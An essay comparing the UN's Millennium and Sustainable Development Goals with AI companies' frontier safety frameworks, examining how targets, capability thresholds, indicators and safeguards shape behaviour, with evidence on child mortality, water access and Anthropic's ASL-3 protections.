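# What the global development goals suggest about threshold-based AI safety commitments

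## What are development targets and AI capability thresholds, and how do they compare?

Since the start of the century, the United Nations and its member states have tracked development against two lists of aims, such as ending extreme poverty and cutting child deaths. The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) ran until 2015, and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) run from then until 2030. Both have three levels. A goal is a broad aim, a target is a specific result, often with a date, and an indicator is a statistic that tracks progress toward the target.

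Frontier safety frameworks are much newer policies in which the companies that build the most capable AI models describe how they will test those models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and how they will respond to what they find. Most of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for a stated response. With both development targets and capability thresholds, a powerful body publicly sets a line in advance, and outsiders can then ask whether that body has crossed it.

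### Two generations of development goals

In September 2000, 189 countries signed the Millennium Declaration, which covered disarmament and UN reform as well as poverty. The MDGs came from its section on development. Officials from the UN Secretariat, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reconciled that section with existing international goals and chose statistics to track each item. The UN Secretary-General published their list of eight goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators in 2001, in an annex to a road map for the whole declaration. Progress was usually measured from a 1990 baseline, so a good part of the period was already over when the list appeared.

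The officials wanted a short list. Goals and targets should be few, stable over time and clear to a broad audience, they argued, because clear numbers can trigger action. The list grew anyway. By January 2008, as UN DESA's *Official list of MDGs* shows, there were 21 targets and 60 indicators, with new targets on employment, reproductive health, HIV treatment and biodiversity. (DESA is the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.)

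Governments negotiated the SDGs, whereas officials had compiled the MDGs. A working group of member states drafted the SDGs after a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 2012, thousands of people took part in consultations, and all 193 member states adopted the goals in 2015. There are 17 goals and 169 targets, and they apply to rich countries as much as to poor ones. The United Nations' current list, *SDG Indicators*, includes changes made in March 2026 and has 234 different indicators. Thirteen of these appear under more than one target, so the list has 251 entries in total.

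Diplomats settled the targets first, and statisticians then had to find indicators for them without reopening the text. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by IAEG-SDGs, the group of statistical experts that looks after the indicators, calls the framework a major achievement on balance but says many targets are too broad for any single statistic. It also cites a 2020 estimate that only about 30 per cent of the targets name a numerical level to reach, which makes it hard to say what success would look like for the rest.

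Each SDG indicator has a custodian agency, an international body such as the Food and Agriculture Organization, which develops the method, gathers comparable figures and checks them with the countries concerned. The figures come mainly from administrative data and household surveys. Administrative data are records kept by the ministries, schools and clinics that deliver a service. Household surveys collect answers directly from a sample of the population, so they do not depend on those records.

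Child mortality shows how goals, targets and indicators fit together. Goal 4 of the MDGs was to reduce child mortality, which by itself is not a specific commitment. Target 4.A was to cut the under-five mortality rate by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. Indicator 4.1 was that rate, the number of children per 1,000 live births who die before their fifth birthday. A country that started at 90 had to get down to 30, which takes a fall of about 4.3 per cent every year for 25 years. The target had two other indicators, the infant mortality rate and the share of one-year-olds vaccinated against measles. Unlike the two mortality rates, the vaccination figure measures a service delivered and doesn't show how many deaths the service prevented.

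### How a frontier safety framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December.

The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework; four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection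 AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Five of the largest developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have since published or updated fuller frameworks, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records, partly because laws in California and the European Union now affect them.

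The frameworks differ a good deal in wording and seriousness, but most follow the same sequence: threat, threshold, evaluation, safeguard, decision.

A company starts by identifying a threat, meaning a plausible way that someone could use a model to cause mass harm, or that a model could cause it on its own. Most of the policies that METR compared include three threats: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the others.

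For each threat, the company then sets a capability threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, reviews this and other options. A limit on computing power is easy to measure, but it catches large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators use such limits, but they can calculate risk from long records of failures, and AI developers have hardly any. Capability is a proxy for risk that is more direct than computing power and easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum defends it as a workable compromise.

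The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests whether the model has the dangerous ability or is getting close to it. Companies usually test before release, and many also test during training and afterwards. A careless test will make a model look weaker than it is, so in seven of the twelve policies the company states that it intends to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation.

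If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must apply two kinds of safeguards. The first protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any restrictions. The second controls how people can use the model, for example by filtering dangerous requests.

Last, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level needs those safeguards while it is still in development. The most demanding element is the pause commitment, a promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready. An early industry paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, described such a promise as part of every framework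 that then existed and as a key requirement of the Seoul commitments. METR compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight.

### From a biological-weapons threshold to its safeguards

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a chain that can be compared with the one on child mortality. The threat is that people without specialist training use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the threshold when it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of this kind that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it.

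The policy does not specify which test is decisive. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, Anthropic for example ran trials to measure how much access to the model helped novices, tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

The required response is called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. Anthropic (2026) set out the four-layer design on its policy page in October 2024. Access controls fit the restrictions to the user, so a vetted researcher can get an exemption. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, check requests and answers in real time and can intervene immediately. Slower monitoring then reviews conversations in more depth. A rapid-response team deals with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round the restrictions. The protections also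 include security measures against theft of the weights.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a fairly clear rule for deployment decisions. The company could deploy a model if its abilities were sufficiently far from the threshold, or if they had passed it and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Since a redesign in 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep the ASL-3 protections or better. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and then inform the board.

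### The two side by side

| | Development target | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A result to reach by a date | A level that triggers duties whenever a model reaches it |
| What it stands in for | Human welfare, through a statistic | Risk, through a test of ability |
| Who sets it | Governments and officials, through the UN | The company that builds the model |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary at first; some laws now require frameworks |
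| Who works under it | 193 states | About a dozen companies |
| Where the data come from | Surveys and records of whole populations | Mostly tests inside the company |
| The welcome report | "We have reached it" | "We have not reached it" |
| After a failure | Work can continue past the date | The harm may be permanent |

Both systems depend on proxies. The MDG indicator for slum dwellers, for example, counted city households with at least one of four faults, such as overcrowding or poor sanitation, because nobody could measure slum life directly. Both systems are also vaguer than their numbered headings suggest. Some SDG targets specify no level to reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the same twelve companies, found that their commitments were often too loose for a reader to determine whether the company had kept them. A firm that copied the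 best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

Development targets and capability thresholds are vague about different things, though. The official MDG list gives targets and indicators, but not what a government must do if the indicators don't improve. Statisticians could therefore say fairly exactly how far a country was from Target 4.A, but no particular consequence followed. Anthropic's table has one column for thresholds and two for responses, but it doesn't include the tests, because the company does not think it can specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. The argument is therefore about whether a model has reached the threshold, since the response is already written down. Most companies describe their thresholds in words, but a few, such as xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

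The two also use different kinds of baseline, though both refer to the past. The baseline for the MDGs was a point in a country's own past. OpenAI compares what a would-be weapon-maker could do with a model to what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. This comparison is hypothetical, so it can't be looked up in a register and someone has to run an experiment or make a judgement.

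The plainest difference is timing. Everyone knew in 2001 that the MDGs were due in 2015, whereas a capability threshold has no date, and a company may discover in the middle of a product cycle that it has reached one. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after a few days of tests, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. A government that is behind schedule has years to notice, but OpenAI had to have its preparations in place before it knew when it would need them.

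Under the "cannot rule out" wording in that announcement, the company has to show that its model is below the threshold, whereas a government has to show that it has reached its target. This difference affects what each is tempted to report. A minister gains by announcing that the country has met its target. A company that announces it has reached a threshold takes on costs, delays and restrictions on its customers, so it has an incentive to find that its model is still below the threshold.

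A case from November 2026 fits the pattern. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. This disagreement is not evidence of bad faith, and Anthropic itself says the threshold has proven difficult to put into practice. OpenAI's announcement about Astra went against the supposed incentive. Companies like to be known for powerful models, and an early warning can make a company look responsible while also advertising its model. Governments' incentives vary too, since a country that hopes for aid may have reasons to look poor. Still, governments and AI companies are tempted to err in different directions, so a check designed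 to catch exaggerated success would target the wrong error in an AI company's report.

The development goals cover 193 states, so researchers can compare countries that did much with countries that did little, and follow both for decades. The AI frameworks come from twelve companies, which all published them within little more than two years. That leaves almost no comparison group, so any claim about what the frameworks have changed will rest on case studies. Global development targets are also averages, so fast progress in a few populous countries can make up for stagnation elsewhere. Strong safeguards at eleven AI developers cannot make up for weak ones at the twelfth, because a person who wants a weapon can go to the twelfth. Companies without any framework matter for the same reason, so a high rate of adoption is less reassuring than it would be for a vaccination programme.

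Outsiders can also check development figures more easily than AI test results, because the populations described exist independently of the government reporting on them. A ministry can inflate its school records, but a donor who doubts them can pay for a survey team to visit households and ask whether the children go to school. This system of measurement took money and time to build. IISD, an institute that follows the UN negotiations, reports that data existed for only half of the SDG indicators in 2015 and now covers nearly all of them. An AI company builds the model, designs many of the tests, runs them and writes up the results. Outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale, but they need the company's permission to examine one still in development or a version without its filters. GovAI judges that Anthropic's new reports add transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.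 The difference between the two fields is one of degree, because national statistical offices also belong to governments, and many poor countries have weak ones.

Finally, missing a development target does not end the programme or prevent another attempt. The MDG target on schooling was to have equal numbers of girls and boys in primary and secondary education "preferably by 2005", and at all levels by 2015 at the latest. When the MDGs expired, the SDGs took up much of the same work with a new deadline. IISD reports that only 36 per cent of the SDG targets with data are now on track or making moderate progress, yet governments continue to work towards them. The children who died in the meantime are still a permanent loss.

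A capability threshold guards against events that may leave no chance to try again. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's framework singles out dangers that are severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. A company with working safeguards may pass a threshold without harming anyone, but stolen model weights or a released pathogen cannot be recalled. A mistake that would set a development programme back a few years could be irreversible with AI, which is a reason to set the threshold well short of the danger and accept some false alarms.

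## Do public targets and thresholds change behaviour?

The first MDG target was to halve the proportion of people living in extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015. The world met it years early, but this is weak evidence that the target worked. Diplomatic Courier's *Sprinting to the Millennium Development Goals Finish Line* attributes the success largely to economic growth in India and China, and China's boom began long before the MDGs were drafted. Because the baseline was 1990, a decade of growth from before the target existed counted towards meeting it. *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) found that poverty in East Asia, where China dominates the figures, fell fast in the 1990s and slightly more slowly after 2002, so China helped the world meet the target without speeding up after it was set.

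Elsewhere poverty did fall faster. If the trends of 1990 to 2002 had continued, 471 million more people would have been in extreme poverty in 2013, with the largest differences in India (225 million) and Africa (150 million). These are rough estimates, since only 36 countries have enough data for a proper comparison. Faster economic growth is an obvious alternative explanation.

Crediting a target with a result requires knowing what would have happened without it. This is harder for the MDGs because officials set most of the main targets by extending existing global trends to 2015, as Terence Wood points out in *Why the MDGs are both too ambitious and not ambitious enough* (Devpolicy, 2013). Meeting such a target may only mean that the trend continued.

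Whether countries met a development target is a poor guide to whether their progress sped up. One target was to halve the share of people without access to an improved source of drinking water. Developing countries beat it easily, as access rose from about 70 per cent in 1990 to 89 per cent in 2015, but access grew by about 0.7 percentage points a year both before and after 2000. Developing countries missed the target of cutting child mortality by two-thirds, reducing it from 100 deaths per 1,000 births to 47, but the rate of decline roughly doubled in the poorest countries.

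### Did progress speed up after 2000?

McArthur and Rasmussen, at the Brookings Institution, compared the pace of progress before and after the MDGs in 154 countries that the World Bank classed as developing in 2000. For child mortality, they worked out each country's average yearly decline before the goals, extended that trend to 2015, and calculated how many more children would have died on the old path. Because the result depends heavily on which years count as "before", they used two baselines, 1990–2000 and 1996–2001. The second is the harder test, since the early 1990s were an unusually bad time for child survival and including them makes almost any later period look good.

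These are averages across countries, with the 1990s as the baseline. The figures for the two mortality measures are percentage declines per year, and the rest are percentage points gained per year.

| Measure | Countries | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | Low-income | 2.01 | 4.34 |
| Child mortality | Middle-income | 3.40 | 3.56 |
| Child mortality | Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.15 | 3.99 |
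| Child mortality | Latin America and Caribbean | 3.75 | 2.87 |
| Maternal mortality | Low-income | 2.10 | 3.35 |
| Primary school completion | Low-income | 0.54 | 1.73 |
| Access to improved water | Low-income | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Access to sanitation | Low-income | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The first row shows a large change. A country with 150 child deaths per 1,000 births in 2000 would have had about 111 in 2015 at the old pace and about 77 at the new one. With the harder baseline, the decline in low-income countries still sped up, from 3.16 to 4.35 per cent a year. Middle-income countries showed no statistically significant change in pace, and Latin America slowed down.

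McArthur and Rasmussen revised their figures in 2018 for a journal version, also called *Change of pace*. According to Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, between 9.7 million and 18.7 million more children survived than if earlier trends had continued. Including mothers, people with HIV and people with tuberculosis brings the total to between 20.9 million and 30.3 million lives, about two thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The journal version reports mixed results on hunger, water and sanitation, and no systematic acceleration in environmental progress.

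The estimate for children is better founded than the total. McArthur and Rasmussen had no earlier trend to extend for AIDS and tuberculosis deaths, because there are hardly any reliable figures from before 2000. In the working paper, they instead counted the deaths that HIV drugs had averted, and assumed that tuberculosis deaths would have stayed at their 2001 level. The two diseases account for about 11 million of the lives in the revised total. Even for children, moving the baseline by a few years almost halves the estimate.

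Four years earlier, Friedman's *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (2013) had reached a much less encouraging conclusion. Friedman took the 19 MDG indicators with enough yearly data between 1990 and 2010 and looked for when each one changed course. He fitted a trend line to each indicator, allowing one break where the line could jump or change slope. He tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the breaking point, kept the year that best fitted the data, and tested whether the change was larger than chance would produce. World leaders signed the Millennium Declaration in September 2000, so he reasoned that it could not have caused a speed-up in 2000 or earlier.

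Across all developing countries, ten of the 19 indicators showed no significant change, six began improving faster in 2000 or earlier, and two slowed down. Only one, the burden of debt payments, began improving faster in 2001 or later. Friedman repeated the analysis for the poorest countries alone, and again for both groups without the countries that had an outsized influence on the result. The debt burden was the only indicator that improved faster after the declaration in all four versions. The break in the child mortality trend came between 1997 and 2000, depending on the version.

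The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they measure different things. Friedman estimates when the pace of progress began to change, while McArthur and Rasmussen compare the average pace before and after 2000. Suppose progress picks up in 1997 and stays fast until 2015. Friedman's method would date the change to 1997 and rule out the MDGs as the cause, while a comparison of averages would show faster progress in the MDG years. Both results would be correct. McArthur and Rasmussen make this point themselves, and argue that it is more important to explain the higher pace than when it began.

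Some of the disagreement also comes from the data. Friedman's series stopped in 2010 and, for lack of yearly figures, left out maternal deaths, hunger and primary school completion. For HIV he used prevalence, the share of people who carry the virus. That share can stay high because treatment keeps people alive, so it misses most of what the drug programmes of the 2000s achieved. Estimates are also revised after publication. In 2010 the UN estimated child mortality in developing countries in 2009 at 66 per 1,000 births, and by 2015 it had lowered that estimate to 58.

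Neither study shows that the MDGs caused anything. McArthur and Rasmussen say they did not test for causality, and Friedman notes that virtually every country signed up, so there is no group without the goals for comparison. All three also accept that the goals might have prevented a slowdown. In that case even an unchanged trend would be a success, so trend lines alone won't settle the argument. McArthur discloses in the paper that from 2002 he managed the UN Millennium Project, the advisory body that drew up a plan for achieving the MDGs.

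Friedman attributes the early breaks to campaigns that were already running before 2000. These campaigns supported aims that governments had agreed at conferences in the 1990s and that the MDGs later brought together. He also ran the same test on nine statistics outside the MDGs, such as food production and military spending, and none of them sped up before 2001, which fits this explanation. His results therefore count against the September 2000 declaration as a turning point, but they leave open whether the earlier targets had an effect.

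Crediting the earlier targets is difficult, however, because the slowest progress on child mortality in decades came right after the World Summit for Children set ten-year goals for children's health in 1990. A target had existed for years before the pace changed, so something else must also have been needed.

The MDGs are most likely to have affected money and organisation. Debt payments fell faster after creditors made new commitments at a UN conference in Monterrey in 2002, and Friedman credits the MDGs with mobilising support for that agreement. Debt relief requires only a decision by a fairly small number of creditors. But the MDGs can't explain all of the decline, because an international debt relief scheme had begun in 1996 and picked up speed in 2000.

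The sequence of events is easier to follow for malaria. In 2005 the Millennium Project recommended mass distribution of insecticide-treated bed nets, and the United States launched a large malaria programme soon afterwards. Malaria deaths fell by 2.7 per cent a year in 2000–2005 and by 5.6 per cent a year in 2005–2013. Estimates of malaria deaths are uncertain, and the Millennium Project was McArthur's own, but the goal was followed by a plan, a funded programme and a faster decline in deaths. McArthur and Rasmussen note that global health gained new institutions and a great deal of money in these years. For sanitation and hunger, where progress was less impressive, they ask which institutions, if any, were responsible for results.

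### The SDGs after ten years

The SDGs have not produced a second acceleration of this kind. Trend data exist for 139 of the 169 targets. According to the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), 15 per cent of these are on track, 21 per cent show moderate progress, 32 per cent show marginal progress, 17 per cent show no progress, and 15 per cent are in a worse position than in 2015. The figure usually cited is 36 per cent, which combines the first two groups, so fewer than half of the targets it covers are on track.

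Child mortality fell by 13 per cent worldwide between 2015 and 2024, or about 1.5 per cent a year. In developing countries it had fallen by about 3 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015. The share of people in extreme poverty is only about three percentage points lower than in 2015, although the target is now to end extreme poverty. Internet use grew quickly, from 40 to 74 per cent of the world's population, but this probably had more to do with the spread of smartphones than with the SDGs.

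The UN's own publicity presents met targets as evidence of what caused the progress. The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) cites the 134 countries that have met the child mortality target, 25 deaths per 1,000 births, as part of its evidence that political will and cooperation can transform lives. But nearly all rich countries were already below that level before the SDGs began.

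Setbacks since 2020 are also weak evidence about the goals' effects, because a pandemic, several wars and heavy debts have held countries back, and nobody knows how they would have fared without the goals. Budgets are a better guide to behaviour, because governments control them directly. Aid from donor governments fell by 6.1 per cent in 2024 and by a further 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record. The United States, until then the largest donor, told the UN General Assembly in March 2025 that it rejected the SDGs, but aid had already begun to fall while it still supported them. This fits a large 2022 review of research on the goals' political effects, in which the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues found that the SDGs had changed how governments and organisations talk about sustainable development, but had seldom changed laws or how money was allocated.

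### What the ASL-3 standard changed at Anthropic

AI thresholds raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards against theft and against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. A company that publishes a threshold and then applies the promised safeguards has kept its word, but it might have built the same safeguards anyway because it feared lawsuits or bad publicity, or because its staff thought them sensible.

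Holden Karnofsky has given an unusually detailed account of what happened inside Anthropic under its safety policy. He worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its own, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's 2026 redesign. He believes that Anthropic's models would not resist jailbreaks as well as they do on the weapons topics the standard covers without something very much like the policy. In his view, researchers prioritised better classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

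Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the live products, keep them fast and cheap, and adapt the products whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. The outside platforms that sell access to Claude had to run the same classifiers. All this involved people in different departments, who had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, some of them would have made the effort and others would not. The protection would then have been weak, because this kind of defence depends on many parts working at once.

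The written record also had an effect. Anthropic produced a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often objected that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The company can still make such changes, but it is harder to make them quietly.

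Karnofsky's verdict on security is mixed. The standard set off a concerted effort across Anthropic and led it to build up its security capacity, which he considers good. Much of the effort went into protecting the model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. He calls those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower bar, which Anthropic could probably have met without the new limits. The next level of safeguards, which he considers out of reach for now, created no comparable urgency.

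Karnofsky has a stake in this account, though his interests pull in two directions. He helped to invent these policies, so he has reason to think that they matter. He was also defending the decision to replace the old version, which gave him a reason to dwell on its faults. He admits that he is quite unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort, which makes him more believable on the narrower claim that the policy caused the work.

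The larger problem is that his evidence covers one company, with no comparison group. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff cared about catastrophic risk before the company had a policy, so a threshold may have much less effect at a developer where few people do. OpenAI also tightened its controls in August 2026, when it believed that its Astra model might have reached a critical level. But its announcement doesn't show what the company would have done without a framework.

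Anthropic's records might allow a partial test of Karnofsky's account. The strongest filters cover a narrow set of weapons topics, so one could compare how quickly jailbreak resistance improved on those topics and on topics the standard did not cover. A wide gap that opened only after the policy appeared would support his account, though not conclusively, since a sensible company might concentrate on the most dangerous topics without any policy. Friedman's question about dates would also help, because the policy can't have caused work that began before September 2023.

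The change Karnofsky describes is also one in effort and safeguards rather than in harm. Harm is harder to measure here than in development, where researchers can count child deaths, because nobody can count the attacks that a filter prevented. The size of the danger is also unclear. Anthropic activated the protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The threshold did make the company act before it had proof of danger, as a precautionary rule should, but whether the action made anyone safer remains unknown.

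### How a public aim coordinates people

The evidence from the two fields has opposite weaknesses. Researchers on the MDGs have decades of figures from more than a hundred countries, but can rarely trace a change in those figures to a decision made because of a goal. At Anthropic, the decisions are fairly easy to trace, but there are almost no figures. Where the development evidence allows a closer look, as with malaria, it suggests much the same mechanism that Karnofsky describes. A public aim gives people who don't report to one another a shared reason to work on the same thing, and gives advocates of that work something to cite.

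That mechanism doesn't need a penalty. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. But someone must have the job of following the goal through. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer was involved in decisions across the company that might affect the filters, and met regularly with the departments concerned. Bed nets had the Millennium Project and then a funded American programme. Sanitation had a target but nobody clearly responsible for it, and it kept improving at about the same rate as before.

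Anthropic has relied more heavily on this mechanism since 2026. It used to back its safety goals with a commitment to delay models if the safeguards were not ready, but it has dropped that commitment from its own plans and now publishes a roadmap of more specific goals. Karnofsky expects people to keep working towards these goals to avoid embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews, but he accepts that it is an open question whether the roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

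## How does the choice of indicator shape what gets done?

People who unite behind a public goal work toward whatever its wording and statistics specify, which may be only a small part of what they care about. The third MDG was to promote gender equality and empower women, but its only target was equal numbers of girls and boys in education. A government could meet that target while women had no protection from violence and little say in politics.

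*The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) collects 11 case studies of this problem, each on one MDG or target. An indicator can work as a standard, which lets others praise or shame whoever is responsible for the result. It can also change how people understand the aim itself, which Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call a knowledge effect. After ministries, donors and researchers have reported on the same statistic for years, they come to treat it as the definition of the problem.

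The case study on gender found that the MDG targets sidelined all but one of the 13 points that governments had agreed at a conference on women in Beijing in 1995. The hunger agenda was narrowed too. Its indicators tracked calories and children's weight for their age, which favoured feeding programmes and supplements, but the World Food Summit of 1996 had also called for support for small farmers, social safety nets and more power for women. Fukuda-Parr and her co-author on the hunger study would have added a measure of food price volatility, because a family that can afford enough food this year may not be able to next year.

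Some indicators were odd choices even for a narrow aim. One of the three indicators for child mortality was measles vaccination, although measles caused only about 4 per cent of deaths among under-fives. The case study suggests that officials chose it because measles vaccination is easy. This criticism is a little unfair, since measles kills few children partly because so many have been vaccinated.

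Setting a numerical target isn't enough to attract money. Between the late 1990s and 2007–2011, the share of donors' aid going to the control of HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases rose from 1 to 7 per cent, while agriculture's share fell from 7 to 5 per cent, even though hunger had a target too. HIV had a strong activist movement that was already winning funds before the MDGs, and the head of the UN's AIDS agency made sure the goals included the disease. Hunger and employment were part of the poverty goal, where the income target got more attention. This fits the evidence on malaria and sanitation, where the target mattered most when someone had the job of using it.

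The case studies are more convincing about what the targets left out than about what would have happened without the targets. They judge the MDGs against the broad agendas of the 1990s, and nobody knows how much of those agendas governments would have carried out without the MDGs. The 2014 journal version of *The Power of Numbers* calls target-setting a valuable but limited and blunt tool.

Much of the trouble came from using one list for several purposes. The officials who compiled the MDGs meant them for reporting, but by 2005 the UN was urging countries to rewrite their national plans around them. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin, in a companion note also called *The Power of Numbers*, argue that what makes a good indicator depends on its purpose. Campaigns need a simple and ambitious outcome. Monitoring needs realistic benchmarks and frequent figures. To hold a particular government to account,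 people need figures they can split by income, sex and ethnicity, and evidence of effort, such as budgets and laws. Planners need a broader set of objectives and local data. They add that an indicator used for campaigning or monitoring should not push people towards the wrong action.

Fukuda-Parr and Yamin also object to dropping an aim because there are no data on it. The compilers of the MDGs mostly kept to aims with agreed indicators and solid data, so they left out democracy, press freedom and violence against women, which were all in the Millennium Declaration. Data on a problem are often missing because nobody in power cared about it, and leaving it out for lack of data makes the neglect worse.

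AI thresholds can mix purposes in the same way. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old table of thresholds and safeguards was meant to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, assess risk for the public, and push the company to act. A very demanding standard may be right as a recommendation but useless as a work plan.

### Safe water and "improved" water

One MDG target was to halve the share of people without safe drinking water, and its indicator was the share using an "improved" source. Improved sources included piped water at home, public taps, boreholes, rainwater, and wells and springs protected against outside contamination. Rivers, lakes and unprotected wells did not count. Surveyors could therefore classify a household by asking where it got its water, without testing the water.

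On this measure, 76 per cent of the world's population had safe water in 1990. Halving the remaining 24 per cent meant reaching 88 per cent, and the world passed that mark in 2010. By 2015 the figure was 91 per cent, according to the WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on sanitation and drinking water* (2015). The report explains in a footnote that the indicator was used as a proxy because most countries had no nationally representative data on whether their water was safe.

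Five countries did have such data. In 2004 and 2005, survey teams tested about 1,600 improved sources in each for bacteria that indicate faecal contamination. *Global Access to Safe Water* (Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram, 2012) compiles the results. The table gives the percentage of sources in which the teams found no such bacteria.

| Country | Piped to the home | Other improved sources |
|---|---|---|
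| Ethiopia | 87.6 | 55.0 |
| Jordan | 99.9 | none sampled |
| Nicaragua | 85.5 | 33.5 |
| Nigeria | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Tajikistan | 88.6 | 82.0 |

In Nicaragua, two thirds of the improved sources outside the home were contaminated, yet they counted as much as piped water in Jordan. The label was also unreliable, since only 44 per cent of Tajikistan's "protected" springs had enough protection to qualify for it.

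Onda and colleagues then estimated contamination in other countries from characteristics such as income, quality of government and rainfall. They estimated that 1.8 billion people used unsafe water in 2010, compared with the official count of 783 million using unimproved sources. Their method also raised the estimated share of people without safe water in 1990 from 23 to 37 per cent, so halving it meant reaching about 18 per cent. By their estimates, the share in 2010 was still 28 per cent, about 10 percentage points short of the target, although the target had officially been met.

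The estimate is rough because it extends results from five countries to most of the world and assumes that sources were as contaminated in 1990 as in 2004–2005, since nobody had earlier data. But the official figure would be a good guide to safety only if contamination were far rarer elsewhere than in these five countries.

The SDGs use a stricter indicator. A household has "safely managed" water if it uses an improved source that is on the premises, available when needed and free from contamination. The WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on Drinking Water, Sanitation and Hygiene* (2017) put coverage in 2015 at 71 per cent, 20 percentage points below the figure for the same year under the old measure. Dirty water explains only part of the gap. About three quarters of people had an improved source free from contamination, about three quarters had one on the premises, and eight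 in ten had water when they needed it.

The data for this better indicator were much worse at first. The 2015 estimate of 71 per cent was based on 96 countries with only 35 per cent of the world's people. *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000-2024* (2025), from the WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme, uses estimates from 160 countries and puts the 2015 figure at 68 per cent. Coverage had reached 74 per cent by 2024, leaving 2.1 billion people without safely managed water.

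The old indicator may have affected what governments built. A shared borehole counted as much as a tap in the kitchen, and testing or treating the water did not count. In the least developed countries, the share of people with improved water rose from 51 to 69 per cent between 1990 and 2015, but the share with piped water at home rose only from 7 to 12 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from other improved sources, which were dirtier than piped water in all four countries where the teams tested both, though only slightly in Nigeria. That doesn't prove the indicator caused the choice, because a poor country might sensibly start with boreholes whatever the UN counted, and a borehole is usually better than a river. Onda and colleagues also say that there was no credible alternative indicator when the MDGs began.

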